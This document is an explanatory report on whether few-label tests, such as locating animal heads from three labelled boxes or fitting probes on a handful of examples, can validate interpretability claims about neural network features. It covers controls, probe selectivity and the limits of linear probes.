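# Using few-shot downstream tasks to validate interpretability findings

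## Features, readouts and what a few-label test is meant to show

Interpretability research studies what happens inside trained neural networks. Many of its findings are claims about what a pattern in a network's internal numbers represents, such as heads or negative sentiment. These claims are hard to check. One simple test is to use the pattern for a small practical task, with only a handful of labelled examples to connect the two. If three labelled photographs are enough to turn a "head" pattern into a working head-finder, the network may already have had a concept of heads. The strength of this evidence depends on what else could explain the success.

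### Activations, features and concepts

A network trained to recognise animals might cut a photograph into a grid of small patches, pass them through a series of layers and output "dog" or "heron". At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every patch, perhaps 768 of them. That list, a vector, is the patch's activation at that layer. The network learned to compute these numbers during training, and nobody chose what any of them should mean.

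Reading activations one unit at a time works badly because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Most methods therefore look for directions, which are weighted combinations of many units. In this report, a feature is any direction, unit or pattern in the activations that an interpretability method has picked out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines the term more strictly, requiring that a feature's activity predict a concept and also be causally relevant to it. The looser definition is better suited to testing whether a feature matters, because the stricter one already assumes that it does, though the stricter one is a reasonable standard to apply at the end of an investigation.

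A concept is a property of inputs that people can name, such as "head". Barez and colleagues also use the word for units of information that people have no name for. Networks may well contain many of these, but a labelled test cannot detect them directly because nobody could write the labels. The concepts at issue here are nameable and also the model's own, meaning that the network distinguished them before anyone introduced labels. On a stricter reading, the network must also use them in its computation.

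Many of the features now under discussion come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a second, smaller network trained to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Each item, called a latent, has a fixed direction and a level of activity that changes with the input. In symbols, h ≈ Dz, where h is the activation, the columns of D are the latents' directions, and z lists their levels of activity, nearly all of them zero. In its standard form the training minimises

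‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term penalizes reconstructions that differ from the original activation. The other term sums the latents' activity levels and multiplies the total by a constant λ, which penalizes using too much of the dictionary at once. The dictionary is large. With eight latents for every number in the activation, the animal network's SAE would have 6,144 latents. Some variants fix how many latents may be active at a time, and Barez and colleagues give 32 to 150 as the usual range.

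No labels are used at any point, so the latents have no names. To name one, a person looks at the image patches on which it is most active. If latent 2,041 is most active on patches showing a dog's head, a heron's head and a cow's head, the person names it "head".

### Why the name needs a check

Researchers can't check that name against a list of the network's true concepts, because nobody has such a list for a network that learned from photographs. They can, however, build small networks whose concepts they know in advance.

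Looking at the most active examples is a poor substitute. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) report that this procedure often yields plausible explanations for arbitrary directions. They also describe a case in which people interpreted the same directions in a language model very differently depending on which dataset the examples came from. Work collected in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that SAEs find apparently interpretable features even in untrained networks with random weights.

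A more ordinary reason for doubt is that networks often solve problems in ways people would not. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognise elephants more by their hide than by their shape, and models that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Similarly, an animal network might have a latent that is active on heads because heads have eyes, or because ears make a sharp outline against the sky. The label "head" would then be the researcher's summary of a few pictures, and it could fail on the next one. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes the general difficulty as knowing which features correspond to human concepts and how to determine this. It adds that the features in well-known demonstrations may be unrepresentative of the rest.

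The remaining option is to treat the latent's name as a hypothesis and derive predictions from it. If the latent represents "head", it should be good for finding heads.

### The test, step by step

The few-label test turns that prediction into a procedure. For the animal network it runs as follows.

1. Pass a large number of unlabelled photographs through the network and extract features from its activations, for instance by training an SAE on them.
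2. Mark the heads in a few photographs. "Few" means anything from one to a few dozen; the best-known version, which locates animal parts, uses three.
3. Fit a readout that connects the features to the marks.
4. Apply the readout to photographs it has never met, and score it.

The network itself stays frozen throughout. Only the readout learns from the labels.

A readout is whatever turns activations or features into an answer to the task. A very simple one picks the single latent that is most active inside the marks and least active outside them, and classifies every patch where that latent is active as a head. A linear readout gives each patch the score w·f + b, where f is the patch's list of feature values and the labels determine the weights w and the constant b. More complex readouts are small neural networks. Researchers call a readout that has learned from labels a probe, and its purpose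 differs from that of an ordinary classifier. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) describes the aim as measuring how easy a property is to decode from the activations, and warns that a large probe may learn the task on its own.

Probing usually takes far more than a few labels. Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, fitted a linear probe for "snakes" on 4,374 images and treated a probe's success as evidence that the network has learned the concept. The few-label test relies on the same kind of inference but uses a tiny fraction of the labels. The hope is that three photographs are too few to teach a readout what a head is, so most of that knowledge must have come from the network.

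Plain accuracy is misleading here. If a photograph has 196 patches and the head covers ten of them, a readout that labels every patch "no head" is about 95% accurate but detects none of the head patches. A common alternative is AUROC, the chance that the readout gives a randomly chosen positive example (a head patch) a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and 1 means that every head patch scores higher than every other patch. The readout that labels every patch "no head" gives them all the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5 when ties count as half.

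### Three claims that a success might support

If the readout does well on new photographs, people draw at least three different conclusions, which are easy to confuse.

- Presence: the activations contain information about where the head is.
- Access: the network has laid that information out so that a simple readout finds it quickly.
- Use: the network relies on the information when it decides what animal it is looking at.

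Presence is the easiest to establish. A person can find the head by looking at the photograph, so the pixels already contain the information, and the activations will contain it too unless the network has discarded it. Access reflects the network's own processing. Neuroscientists make the same distinction for the eye. The cells that carry signals out of the retina hold all the information available to vision, but in a form that later cells cannot easily read. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) cites this example in its critique of the "decoder's dictum", the assumption that whatever a researcher can decode from brain activity is what the activity represents.

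They object to inferring that the brain uses information just because a decoder can read it. A linear decoder will exploit any difference between two conditions, whether or not the brain does anything with it. In one brain-scanning experiment they discuss, a classifier identified visual motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex but only 65% from V5, although V5 is the area specialised for motion. Ranking the two areas by decoding accuracy would get their roles backwards. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, apply the point to artificial networks and recommend removing or changing the information, then checking whether later computation changes as expected. Changing an activation to observe the effect on the output is an intervention, and a few-label test does not include one.

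Which of these claims must hold for the network to "have" the concept of a head is partly a philosophical question. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) requires, among other criteria, that a system use the information about a property and be able, at least in principle, to get the property wrong, as a head feature does when it responds to a doorknob. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the requirement about error, arguing that misrepresentation explains nothing by itself. The looser reading of "the model's own concept" requires only that the information be accessible and that the layout existed before the labels arrived, while the stricter reading also requires that the model use the information.

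### How much a success should count

Success on a few-label test supports any of these claims only to the extent that success is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. A readout with an AUROC of 0.95 may therefore be very weak evidence for a claim, because a score that high may be almost as likely if the claim is false.

Some invented numbers make this concrete. Let the claim be that the animal network has its own concept of a head, and let "success" mean an AUROC above some bar fixed in advance. A researcher starts out undecided, with a belief of 0.5. If the claim is true, the test succeeds with probability 0.9. Write b for the probability that it succeeds even though the claim is false. By Bayes' theorem, the researcher's belief after a success should be

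(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × b)

If b is 0.8, because nearly any set of features would have passed, this comes to 0.45 / 0.85, or 0.53, and the researcher has learned almost nothing. If b is 0.2, it comes to 0.45 / 0.55, or 0.82. Replacing the chances of passing with the chances of failing in the same formula gives the probability after a failed test.

| Chance of success if the claim is false (invented) | Belief after a success | Belief after a failure |
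|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.11 |

The starting belief matters too. A sceptic who began at 0.1 would reach only 0.33 after a success in the more favourable case.

The same success can support some claims much more than others. Suppose the animal network computes where the head is but tells dogs from herons entirely by fur and feathers. The few-label test would go just as well as if the network relied on heads, so b is high for the claim of use, and a success changes our belief in that claim very little. A success seems to be stronger evidence of access, because three labels would seldom be enough to recover the information if it were scattered through the activations in some tangled form. It adds little support for presence, which was almost certain from the start.

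In practice b is unknown, so researchers estimate it with controls, which repeat the test in a setting where the claimed concept cannot cause success. They can replace the SAE's latents with random directions, give the network random weights, or shuffle the labels, as in the control tasks devised by critics of probing. If eight out of ten sets of random features pass the test, b is about 0.8. Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers* that a probe's score, such as 87.8, cannot be judged high or low without a comparison, and notes that probes decode a significant amount of information even from random features. The dead salmon of the paper's title was also a control. In 2009 researchers put the dead fish in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found that the standard analysis still reported brain activity that predicted social emotions.

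A control measures only the kind of false success that it reproduces. Suppose the head happens to be against the sky in all three marked photographs. A readout may then learn to find outlines against the sky, and it will do well on new photographs as long as the coincidence holds. Random features might fail that test completely, and the resulting estimate of b would be too low because the control doesn't account for the coincidence.

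Much of the disagreement over few-label tests is about how large b is and which of the claims is worth testing. Supporters hold that a few labels can identify a concept but not create one, so success shows that the network had already learned it. Critics of probing answer that a flexible enough readout can succeed on activations that were never organised around the concept. Others think few-label tests are not enough, because only an intervention can show that the network uses what the readout finds. Pragmatists care less about whether the concept is the network's own, and judge a feature by whether it performs a useful task better than the alternatives.

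## The case for the test: locating object parts from three labelled examples

The case for few-label tests starts from how little information three labels contain. Suppose each photograph has a grid of 14 by 14 patches and a person marks the head with a rectangle. The grid allows 11,025 different rectangles, so each marked photograph conveys at most log₂ 11,025, or about 13.4 bits, and three convey at most about 40. Forty bits are enough to pick one item from a list of a trillion, but far too few to describe what heads look like from the front and the side, with fur or feathers, in sun and in shade.

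Supporters of the test therefore think that most of the knowledge behind a successful readout comes from the trained network. In their view, the three labelled boxes only attach a name to something the network had already learned, much as a tourist who knows what a lighthouse is can learn the local word for it from someone pointing at one.

The argument has two gaps. First, simple rules also need few bits. If heads were always near the top left corner of the picture, the readout could learn that from three boxes and would succeed without any concept of a head. Second, the knowledge could come from the readout itself, if its designers built in assumptions about how an animal's parts fit together or trained some of it on unlabelled photographs. How much these gaps matter depends on the experiment. The best-known experiments come from Quanshi Zhang and colleagues at the University of California,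 Los Angeles.

### Growing a model of a head from three boxes

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Growing Interpretable Part Graphs on ConvNets via Multi-Shot Learning*, worked with VGG-16, a convolutional image classifier trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. Each of its layers contains many filters. Each filter slides across the picture and produces a map of responses, with high numbers wherever the picture matches what the filter detects. A single filter may respond to both the head and the neck of a horse, so the researchers could not just look for a "head filter".

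They built an And-Or graph, a tree in which an "or" node selects one of its branches and an "and" node combines all of them. The top node represents the head and is an "or" node with three templates, such as a black sheep's head from the front and a white sheep's head from the side. Each template is an "and" node that combines many patterns. Some patterns correspond to pieces of the head, like a corner of the nose, and others to its surroundings, like the neck. A pattern consists of one filter and a square region of the picture about 75 pixels wide, within which the pattern may shift to fit the animal's pose.

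Building the graph takes four steps.

1. A person draws a box around the head in one photograph for each template, three boxes in all.
2. The program lists every candidate pattern, meaning every filter in the last nine convolutional layers at every position.
3. It scores each candidate. A candidate scores well if it responds strongly in the marked photograph and its position there is a good guide to where the box is. It also scores well if it responds strongly, with little shifting, in the unmarked photographs of the same kind of animal.
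4. It keeps the top scorers and removes near-duplicates.

To find the head in a new photograph, the program places each pattern at its best-fitting location and adds a stored displacement, such as 20 pixels up and to the left, to estimate the head's centre. This gives thousands of estimates. The program chooses the point that agrees best with them, limiting the influence of any stray estimate, and then selects the template with the highest total score.

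Zhang and colleagues tested this on animals from three image collections: six kinds from Pascal VOC, thirty from ImageNet, and the birds of CUB200. CUB200 has about 11,800 photographs of 200 bird species, which they treated as one category. They counted a prediction as correct if the predicted centre fell inside the true box. They then repeated the test with four boxes per template, twelve in all. For comparison, they trained Fast R-CNN, a standard object detector, by adjusting its weights to fit the labelled boxes.

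| Pascal animals, centre accuracy (%) | 3 boxes | 12 boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Head, And-Or graph | 73.0 | 75.1 |
| Head, Fast R-CNN | 32.7 | 54.5 |
| Torso, And-Or graph | 87.7 | 88.5 |
| Torso, Fast R-CNN | 66.9 | 78.4 |

When the number of labelled boxes rose from three to twelve, the detector improved by 22 points on heads and the graph improved by 2. Across Zhang and colleagues' tests, the graph gained 0.9 to 2.9 points from the nine extra boxes, which they took as a sign that three boxes had already been enough to find roughly the right patterns. The reasoning is that a system that learns heads from labels should keep improving as it gets more of them, as the detector did, while a system that uses labels only to look up something already in the network should improve quickly and then level off. They added that the way to do better would be to define more templates, for more poses, rather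 than mark more boxes for the existing ones.

This is a reasonable interpretation, but any readout with little room to adjust will also level off early. If the program had ignored the photographs and always guessed the average position of the marked heads, nine more boxes would hardly have changed its guess. The flat curve shows that the readout has stopped learning from the labels, but it doesn't show what the readout had learned by then.

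The curve was also less flat on other measures. When the predicted box had to overlap the true one by at least half (their shared area divided by the total area they cover), the graph's score rose from 29.2% to 34.6% on Pascal heads and from 40.1% to 55.0% on ImageNet heads. Some of that gain may have nothing to do with concepts, because the graph gives each template a fixed box size, the average of its marked boxes, and four boxes give a better average than one. Box size cannot explain the result on birds, which was measured by the distance between the predicted and true centres. The average error for bird heads fell by about a third, from 0.112 to 0.076, so on birds, at least, three boxes had not been enough for the graph to find everything.

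### Removing the labels from the search

In the 2017 method, the labels help decide which patterns enter the graph, so a critic could say that the labels shaped the features. In a follow-up, *Interpreting CNN Knowledge Via An Explanatory Graph*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2018) extracted patterns from the network without part labels, then used three boxes to connect some of those patterns to the word "head". This is much closer to the procedure for a sparse autoencoder, where researchers name the features only after training.

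The explanatory graph has one layer for each of four convolutional layers in VGG-16. Each filter gets a fixed number of nodes, 40 in the two lower layers and 20 in the two upper ones, and each node is meant to represent one thing the filter responds to. A pattern counts as a real part if it keeps a stable position relative to other parts, and as noise if it doesn't. For example, if a filter responds to beaks, its response should appear at about the same offset from the responses to eyes and foreheads across photographs, while a response to a random twig will not.

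Each node below the top layer is linked to 15 nodes in the layer above and has an expected offset from each of them. For a node V and a location x in the filter's map, the score is

S(V, x) = F(x) × P(x | V)

where F(x) is the strength of the filter's response at x, and P(x | V) is high when x lies where the linked nodes predict. The program assigns responses to nodes, adjusts the expected positions and links to fit those assignments better, and repeats this twenty times. Responses that fit no node go to a catch-all category for noise. On a new photograph, each node takes the location with the highest score.

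To check that nodes track real body parts, Zhang and colleagues devised a measure called location instability. For each photograph, they computed the distance from the node's location to three landmarks that people had marked: the head, the back and the tail. If a node always lands on the beak, its distance from the head should hardly change from one bird to the next. The instability is the average spread of the three distances,

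(σ_head + σ_back + σ_tail) / 3

where each σ is the standard deviation of one distance over photographs, as a fraction of the picture's diagonal. They took the 500 highest-scoring nodes and the 20 best photographs for each. For VGG-16 the average instability was 0.064, against 0.140 for raw filters. Nodes also beat raw filters in two deeper classifiers (0.085 against 0.133 in one, 0.086 against 0.135 in the other) and in the encoder of an image generator (0.107 against 0.194).

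These numbers are less impressive than they look, because the program selects responses that keep stable positions relative to one another, and the measure then gives higher scores for stable distances. The test is not entirely circular, since the landmarks come from people and not from the graph. Still, a node that represented nothing and landed on the exact middle of every picture would also score well if the animals were posed alike.

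The program uses the three boxes last. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) explain how it uses a box to select nodes in *Explanatory Graphs for CNNs*, a longer version of the study. The program multiplies each node's score on the marked photograph by a number that decreases with the node's distance from the marked position, then keeps the nodes with the highest products. It also stores each node's displacement from the head. It fits no weights, so the labels have much less influence than in an ordinary probe.

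The table gives the average error in locating heads from three labelled boxes. The error is the distance between the predicted and true centres, normalized by the size of the picture, so lower is better.

| Method | CUB200 birds | Pascal animals | ImageNet animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanatory graph (patterns found without part labels) | 0.086 | 0.177 | 0.125 |
| And-Or graph (patterns found with the labels) | 0.092 | 0.177 | 0.134 |
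| Linear readout on a late layer of the same network | 0.312 | 0.244 | 0.184 |
| Best result outside the two graph methods | 0.233 | 0.244 | 0.184 |

The two top rows are the best evidence in these papers for the favourable view. Taking the labels out of the search for patterns made the results slightly better by this measure, when it should have made them worse if the labels were mainly responsible for them. The explanatory graph did less well on the stricter overlap measure. The longer paper reports 20.3% for it on Pascal heads, well below the 29.2% that the label-guided graph had reached in 2017, although the two were nearly level on ImageNet animals, at 39.1% and 40.1%. Zhang and colleagues point out that their method estimates a part's centre and makes no serious attempt to estimate its size. Even so, on Pascal the labels seem to have helped shape the patterns as well as name them. The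 average also hides a failure on cows, where the graph's error of 0.258 was worse than that of the plain linear readout.

### What else could have found the heads

The count of three covers only the part labels. Before building any graph, the researchers retrained VGG-16 separately for each kind of animal to tell that animal from background, using photographs in which people had already boxed the whole animal. This does not defeat the argument, because nobody marked a head at that stage and the competing methods had the same boxes available. But the birds result applies to a network specialised in telling birds from background, and the original classifier might not have done as well.

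Zhang and colleagues also used the whole-animal boxes to crop every photograph to the animal, in both training and testing, so that the score would reflect how well a method found the part rather than how well it found the animal. That is sensible for comparing methods, but it makes simple rules about position far more effective. A heron's head could be anywhere in an uncropped photograph, but it is probably near the top of a crop that fits the heron tightly.

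The explanatory graph is well suited to exploiting this. Nodes in its top layer have no layer above them to link to, so the graph ties each one to a usual position within the crop, and lower nodes take their positions from the top ones. If every node landed on its usual position regardless of what the photograph showed, the program would give the same answer every time for a given template, roughly where the person drew the box. A good score may therefore partly reflect guessing the usual position.

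The linear readout in the table used the same retrained network and the same three boxes as the graph, but its error on birds was more than three times as large. This may be because information about parts is present in the middle layers, which the graph uses, but mostly gone by the late layer that the linear readout used. The graph's assumptions about stable positions may also account for much of its advantage. These explanations could both be true, and the comparison cannot separate them because it changes the layer and the readout together.

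The number of patterns in each template is a further complication. In the 2017 graph, a template used 4,576 patterns on average. With 512 filters in each of the VGG-16 layers concerned, the explanatory graph has 61,440 nodes in total. Each template used a tenth of them (about 6,100) on birds and ImageNet animals, and four tenths (about 24,600) on Pascal, so a head template doesn't resemble a single "head" feature. When four tenths of the nodes contribute, many must sit on legs, backs and tails, and they help because the position of the rest of a cow indicates where its head should be. The test's success supports the claim that the network responds consistently to landmarks all over the body. This is a real finding, but it is weaker than the claim that the network has a concept of a head, and it provides almost no evidence that any single node should be called a head feature.

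Two controls would have helped to settle these doubts, but neither the 2017 paper nor the 2018 ones include them. One is to guess the average position of the marked heads every time, which would show how much of the score comes from cropping and typical poses. The closest the papers come is a version of the linear readout that also received each patch's horizontal and vertical position. Its errors matched those of the readout without positions to three decimal places on all three collections. This doesn't show how well position alone would do. It might still do well, because adding two numbers to thousands of others can easily make no difference to a readout.

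By a rough calculation, the missing control, always guessing the middle of the crop, might have beaten several of the competing methods. Its average error would be 0.27 if heads were scattered evenly over the whole crop. This assumes that the crops are square and that errors are fractions of the picture's diagonal, as in the instability measure. The linear readout's error was 0.312 on birds, and Fast R-CNN's was above 0.4. Beating these methods by a wide margin therefore means less than it seems to.

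Real heads are not scattered evenly, so guessing their average position should do better than 0.27. If head positions are normally distributed around that average, the guess would match the explanatory graph when their standard deviation is about 10% of the crop's width for birds, 14% for ImageNet animals and 20% for Pascal animals. Birds face left in some photographs and right in others, so their heads very likely vary by more than 10%, and the result on birds probably reflects something the network detects in the picture. For Pascal, a standard deviation of 20% is plausible, so the graph may have been little better than guessing the average position.

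The other control is to run the whole procedure on a network with random weights. If the graph found heads nearly as well in an untrained VGG-16, the graph's assumptions, the unlabelled photographs and the general design of convolutional networks would explain the result, which would no longer support the claim that training had produced a concept of heads. If the error rose to the level of a blind guess, those three factors alone could not explain the result.

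The untrained network might also do well. Cao and Wu (2021), in *A Random CNN Sees Objects*, added up the responses of all the filters at each location, marked the locations above the average as the object, and drew a box around them. With a trained ResNet-50, another convolutional classifier, 44.8% of the boxes on CUB200 birds overlapped the true box by at least half, compared with 41.8% with random weights. Using the whole picture as the box gave only 19.1%, so the untrained ResNet-50 was finding birds. An untrained VGG-16 reached 33.5%. They argue that this happens because backgrounds tend to be smoother than objects, and smooth regions are more likely to end up with zero responses as the signal passes through the layers.

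Finding a whole bird is easier than finding its head, and Zhang's experiments skipped the easier task by cropping the images first. The trained network's 44.8% is also a weak benchmark, since a detector trained on boxes reached 96.2%. The finding shows that random filters respond to the layout of a picture in a regular way, and the explanatory graph is a tool for finding regular layouts. This gives some reason to think that b from the earlier calculation, the chance of success when the claim is false, is not small for the best-known few-label test. But the finding doesn't show that an untrained network would have passed the three-box test, and b remains unmeasured.

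### Few labels on image generators and newer vision models

A simpler readout avoids some of these problems. Xu and Zheng (2021), in *Linear Semantics in Generative Adversarial Networks*, studied networks that produce realistic pictures from random numbers. For each pixel of a generated picture, they collected the activations at that position from all the generator's internal layers into one vector x. They computed Tx, where T is a matrix with one row for each class, such as hair, nose or hat, and assigned the pixel to the class with the highest value. This readout classifies each pixel separately, so it has no built-in assumptions about how the parts of a face fit together.

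They fitted T on 1, 4, 8 or 16 annotated pictures and compared the results with those from fitting it on 51,200. The score is the overlap between the predicted and correct regions, averaged over classes.

| Annotated pictures | Faces | Bedrooms | Churches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.6 | 21.5 | 19.7 |
| 4 | 64.8 | 36.5 | 24.2 |
| 16 | 70.2 | 42.2 | 27.7 |
| 51,200 | 79.7 | 53.9 | 37.7 |

With sixteen pictures, the readout reached 88% of its full-data score on faces, 78% on bedrooms and 73% on churches. More complicated readouts hardly helped. With the full data, the better of two nonlinear ones scored 81.0 on faces. Xu and Zheng say it is no surprise that the activations contain the information, since the generator makes the picture from them, and that the interesting question is how easily a readout can extract it. Their results are good evidence that the information is accessible as well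 as present.

Each annotated picture has a label for every pixel, though, which provides far more information than one box. The labels also came from another network, trained on masks that people had drawn, so the score measures agreement with that network. Position could also be raising the score. The face generator learned from photographs aligned so that the eyes and mouth are always in nearly the same place, and activations can carry information about position even when the readout ignores neighbouring pixels. This may partly explain why a single picture was enough to reach 70% of the full score for faces but only 40% for bedrooms. Scoring an average of the annotated masks as a prediction would show how large the effect is.

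By 2026, engineers were building systems on the assumption that a few labels are enough. *One-Shot Adaptive Segmentation For Scientific Images* (2026) describes a method for finding a new kind of object from one annotated picture. The method runs that picture and the new ones through DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels, and finds patches in the new pictures whose activations match those inside the annotated region. It then passes those locations to SAM, a model that outlines whatever object a point or box indicates. *RAP* (2026) combines DINOv3 with SAM's successor in a similar way to segment medical images from a few examples. Neither method requires further training.

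The case for the test is stronger partly because DINOv3 was trained without category labels, so any grouping of similar parts in its activations cannot have come from them. A good final outline would still be ambiguous evidence about DINOv3's concepts, because SAM draws the boundaries and can turn a roughly placed point into a precise shape. The matching step would therefore need its own score, measured before SAM is applied.

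## The objection that the readout does the work

SAM, the outlining model, is a readout with its own prior knowledge. An ordinary probe starts with none but can learn some from its labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) ask whether a high score means that the activations encode a property or that the probe has "just learned the task". They point out that a flexible enough probe with enough labels can learn any task from activations that preserve everything in the input.

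A probe that labels words by part of speech might succeed because the network has already sorted nouns from verbs. The probe might instead memorise that "dog" is a noun and "ate" is a verb, which only requires activations that identify the current word.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang's control task measures how well a probe can memorise. They give every distinct word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, with the same frequencies as the real tags. "Dog" might become an adverb, and it then stays an adverb in every sentence. They train the same kind of probe on these arbitrary tags and test it on new sentences. The network cannot have learned the arbitrary categories, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

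selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They ran the comparison on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, with 39,832 training sentences.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Arbitrary tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
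| Linear, squeezed through 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes differ far more in their control scores than in their real scores, which are almost identical. A probe with 1,000 hidden units reached 92.8% on meaningless tags, so its 97.3% on the real ones is weak evidence that ELMo has organised words by part of speech. The linear probe's score is stronger evidence, though that probe still learned most of the meaningless tags. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on arbitrary rules (93.0%) than on real grammar (92.3%).

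A flexible probe can also build a category out of parts that the network kept separate. The multilayer probe often mistook singular names ending in "s", such as the "Systems" in a company's name, for plural ones. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined a cue for plurals with a cue for names, which the linear probe was less able to do. A flexible head-finder could likewise combine eyes, ears and outlines that the network had never put together.

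Selectivity has a weakness of its own. When Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's layers, the linear probe was slightly less accurate on the second layer than on the first (96.6% against 97.2%), but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). They attribute this to the first layer being closer to the words themselves, which makes words easier to tell apart. If so, the control score depends on the activations as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes this objection after testing a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe scored 74.48% on arbitrary tags, which made it look unselective, although another experiment in the paper had suggested the opposite. Low selectivity therefore means that memorisation could explain a probe's success, but doesn't show that it does.

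### Why a linear probe is not automatically safe

A common response to this objection is to use only linear probes, on the grounds that they are too simple to compute a concept that the activations don't already represent. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) offers some theoretical support for using them. It models text as the product of hidden discrete concepts and proves that, under idealised conditions, a network trained to predict the next word ends up with activations that are approximately a linear function of the log-probabilities of those concepts. If real networks come close to those conditions, a linear probe is a natural tool for reading concepts. But a linear probe can also fit labels that correspond to no concept, and with few examples it can always do so.

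A linear probe separates two classes with a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. There are eight ways to colour three dots on a sheet of paper with two colours, and if the dots are not all in a row, a straight line can separate the colours in every case. With four dots there are sixteen ways, and a line can separate the colours in at most fourteen of them.

In general, a hyperplane can split n points in d dimensions in every possible way if n is at most d + 1 and the points are in general position, meaning that no three lie on a line, no four on a plane, and so on. The reason is that the probe needs weights w and a constant b that satisfy

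w·xᵢ + b = yᵢ for every example i

where xᵢ is the activation and yᵢ is +1 or −1. This is a system of n linear equations with d + 1 unknowns. General position makes the equations independent, so there is a solution for any choice of labels.

Activations in Llama-3-8B, a mid-sized language model, have 4,096 dimensions. There are about 16.8 million ways to assign binary labels to 24 examples, and a linear probe on these activations can fit any of them perfectly. Even 23 dimensions would be enough for this. A perfect fit to 24 training examples is therefore no evidence for an interpretability finding.

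The 24 labels don't settle the answer for a new example either. Adding it makes 25 examples, still well below 4,097, so some hyperplanes that fit all the labels classify the new patch as a head and others classify it as background. The fitting procedure selects one of these hyperplanes, usually by preferring small weights. That hyperplane will work on new photographs only if the activations happen to be arranged so that heads fall on the same side of it. Success on held-out examples can therefore be evidence about the network, unlike success on the training examples.

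Having more labels than dimensions does not immediately remove the problem. For points in general position, a linear probe can still fit half of all labellings when n = 2(d + 1), which is 8,194 examples for Llama-3-8B. Real activations are harder to fit. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, note that general position usually fails when data concentrate on low-dimensional structures, and show that the limit then depends on how many dimensions the pieces of the structure span. This matters a great deal for thousands of examples but may not matter for 24, because a probe can fit any labelling of 24 examples that span 23 dimensions.

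*RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the labelled activations used in language-model probing are often nearly separable by a hyperplane. Held-out accuracy still varies widely between concepts. For one 3-billion-parameter model, the paper's probe had an accuracy at the best layer of 99.5% on a dataset of statements about cities and 74.1% on one about hate speech.

Restricting the readout much further does help. A readout that puts a threshold on one latent can produce at most 48 of the 16.8 million possible labellings of 24 examples. Picking the best of the 6,144 latents in the animal network's SAE raises the maximum to about 295,000, or 1.8% of the total, so a perfect fit to arbitrary labels would still be unusual. With only twelve examples, the restriction no longer guarantees this, because there are just 4,096 labellings, and 6,144 latents with up to 24 each could in principle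 cover them all.

Success on held-out examples can still come from memorisation. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored its 71.2% on new sentences because the same words recurred in them. New examples test for memorisation only if they don't share whatever the probe could have memorised. New photographs of the same heron on the same riverbank, for example, would not be an adequate test.

### The reply from information theory

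Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the choice between "the activations encode it" and "the probe learned it". They treat probing as a way to estimate mutual information, the amount that an activation R reveals about a label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing it. A probe's expected cross-entropy is never lower than H(T | R), so subtracting it from H(T) gives a lower bound on the information the activation carries about the label. A more accurate probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex it is.

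The argument rests on the data-processing inequality, the theorem that processing a signal cannot add information about anything else. A probe can rearrange what is in an activation, but if it predicts the labels of new examples better than chance, the activations must have contained information about those labels. Pimentel and colleagues also question penalising a probe for memorising, since knowing a language involves memorising many words. They point out that the best solution to Hewitt and Liang's control task is a lookup table.

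This is a good defence of the claim that the information is present, which was never much in doubt. It doesn't support the claim that "head" is the model's own concept, because the same theorem applies to the network. No layer can contain more information about heads than the raw pixels do, and an untrained network that scrambled the pixels without losing information would contain just as much. Pimentel and colleagues themselves argue that BERT, a widely studied language model, almost certainly gives every sentence different activations. If so, the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and a perfect probe would reveal only facts about language, not about BERT.

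Their measurements show how much of the information can come from the words alone. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. A probe on BERT's activations reduced it to 0.23 bits, and a probe on fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence, reduced it to 0.39 bits. They think the question still worth studying is how easily a probe can extract the information, but they admit that they have no rigorous definition of "easily". Later work has tried to supply one, for example by measuring how short a description of the labels can be, given the activations.

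The disagreement is therefore smaller than it looks, because Pimentel and colleagues are right about whether the information is present, and Hewitt and Liang mainly worry about how accessible it is. Accessibility matters more for deciding whether a concept is the model's own.

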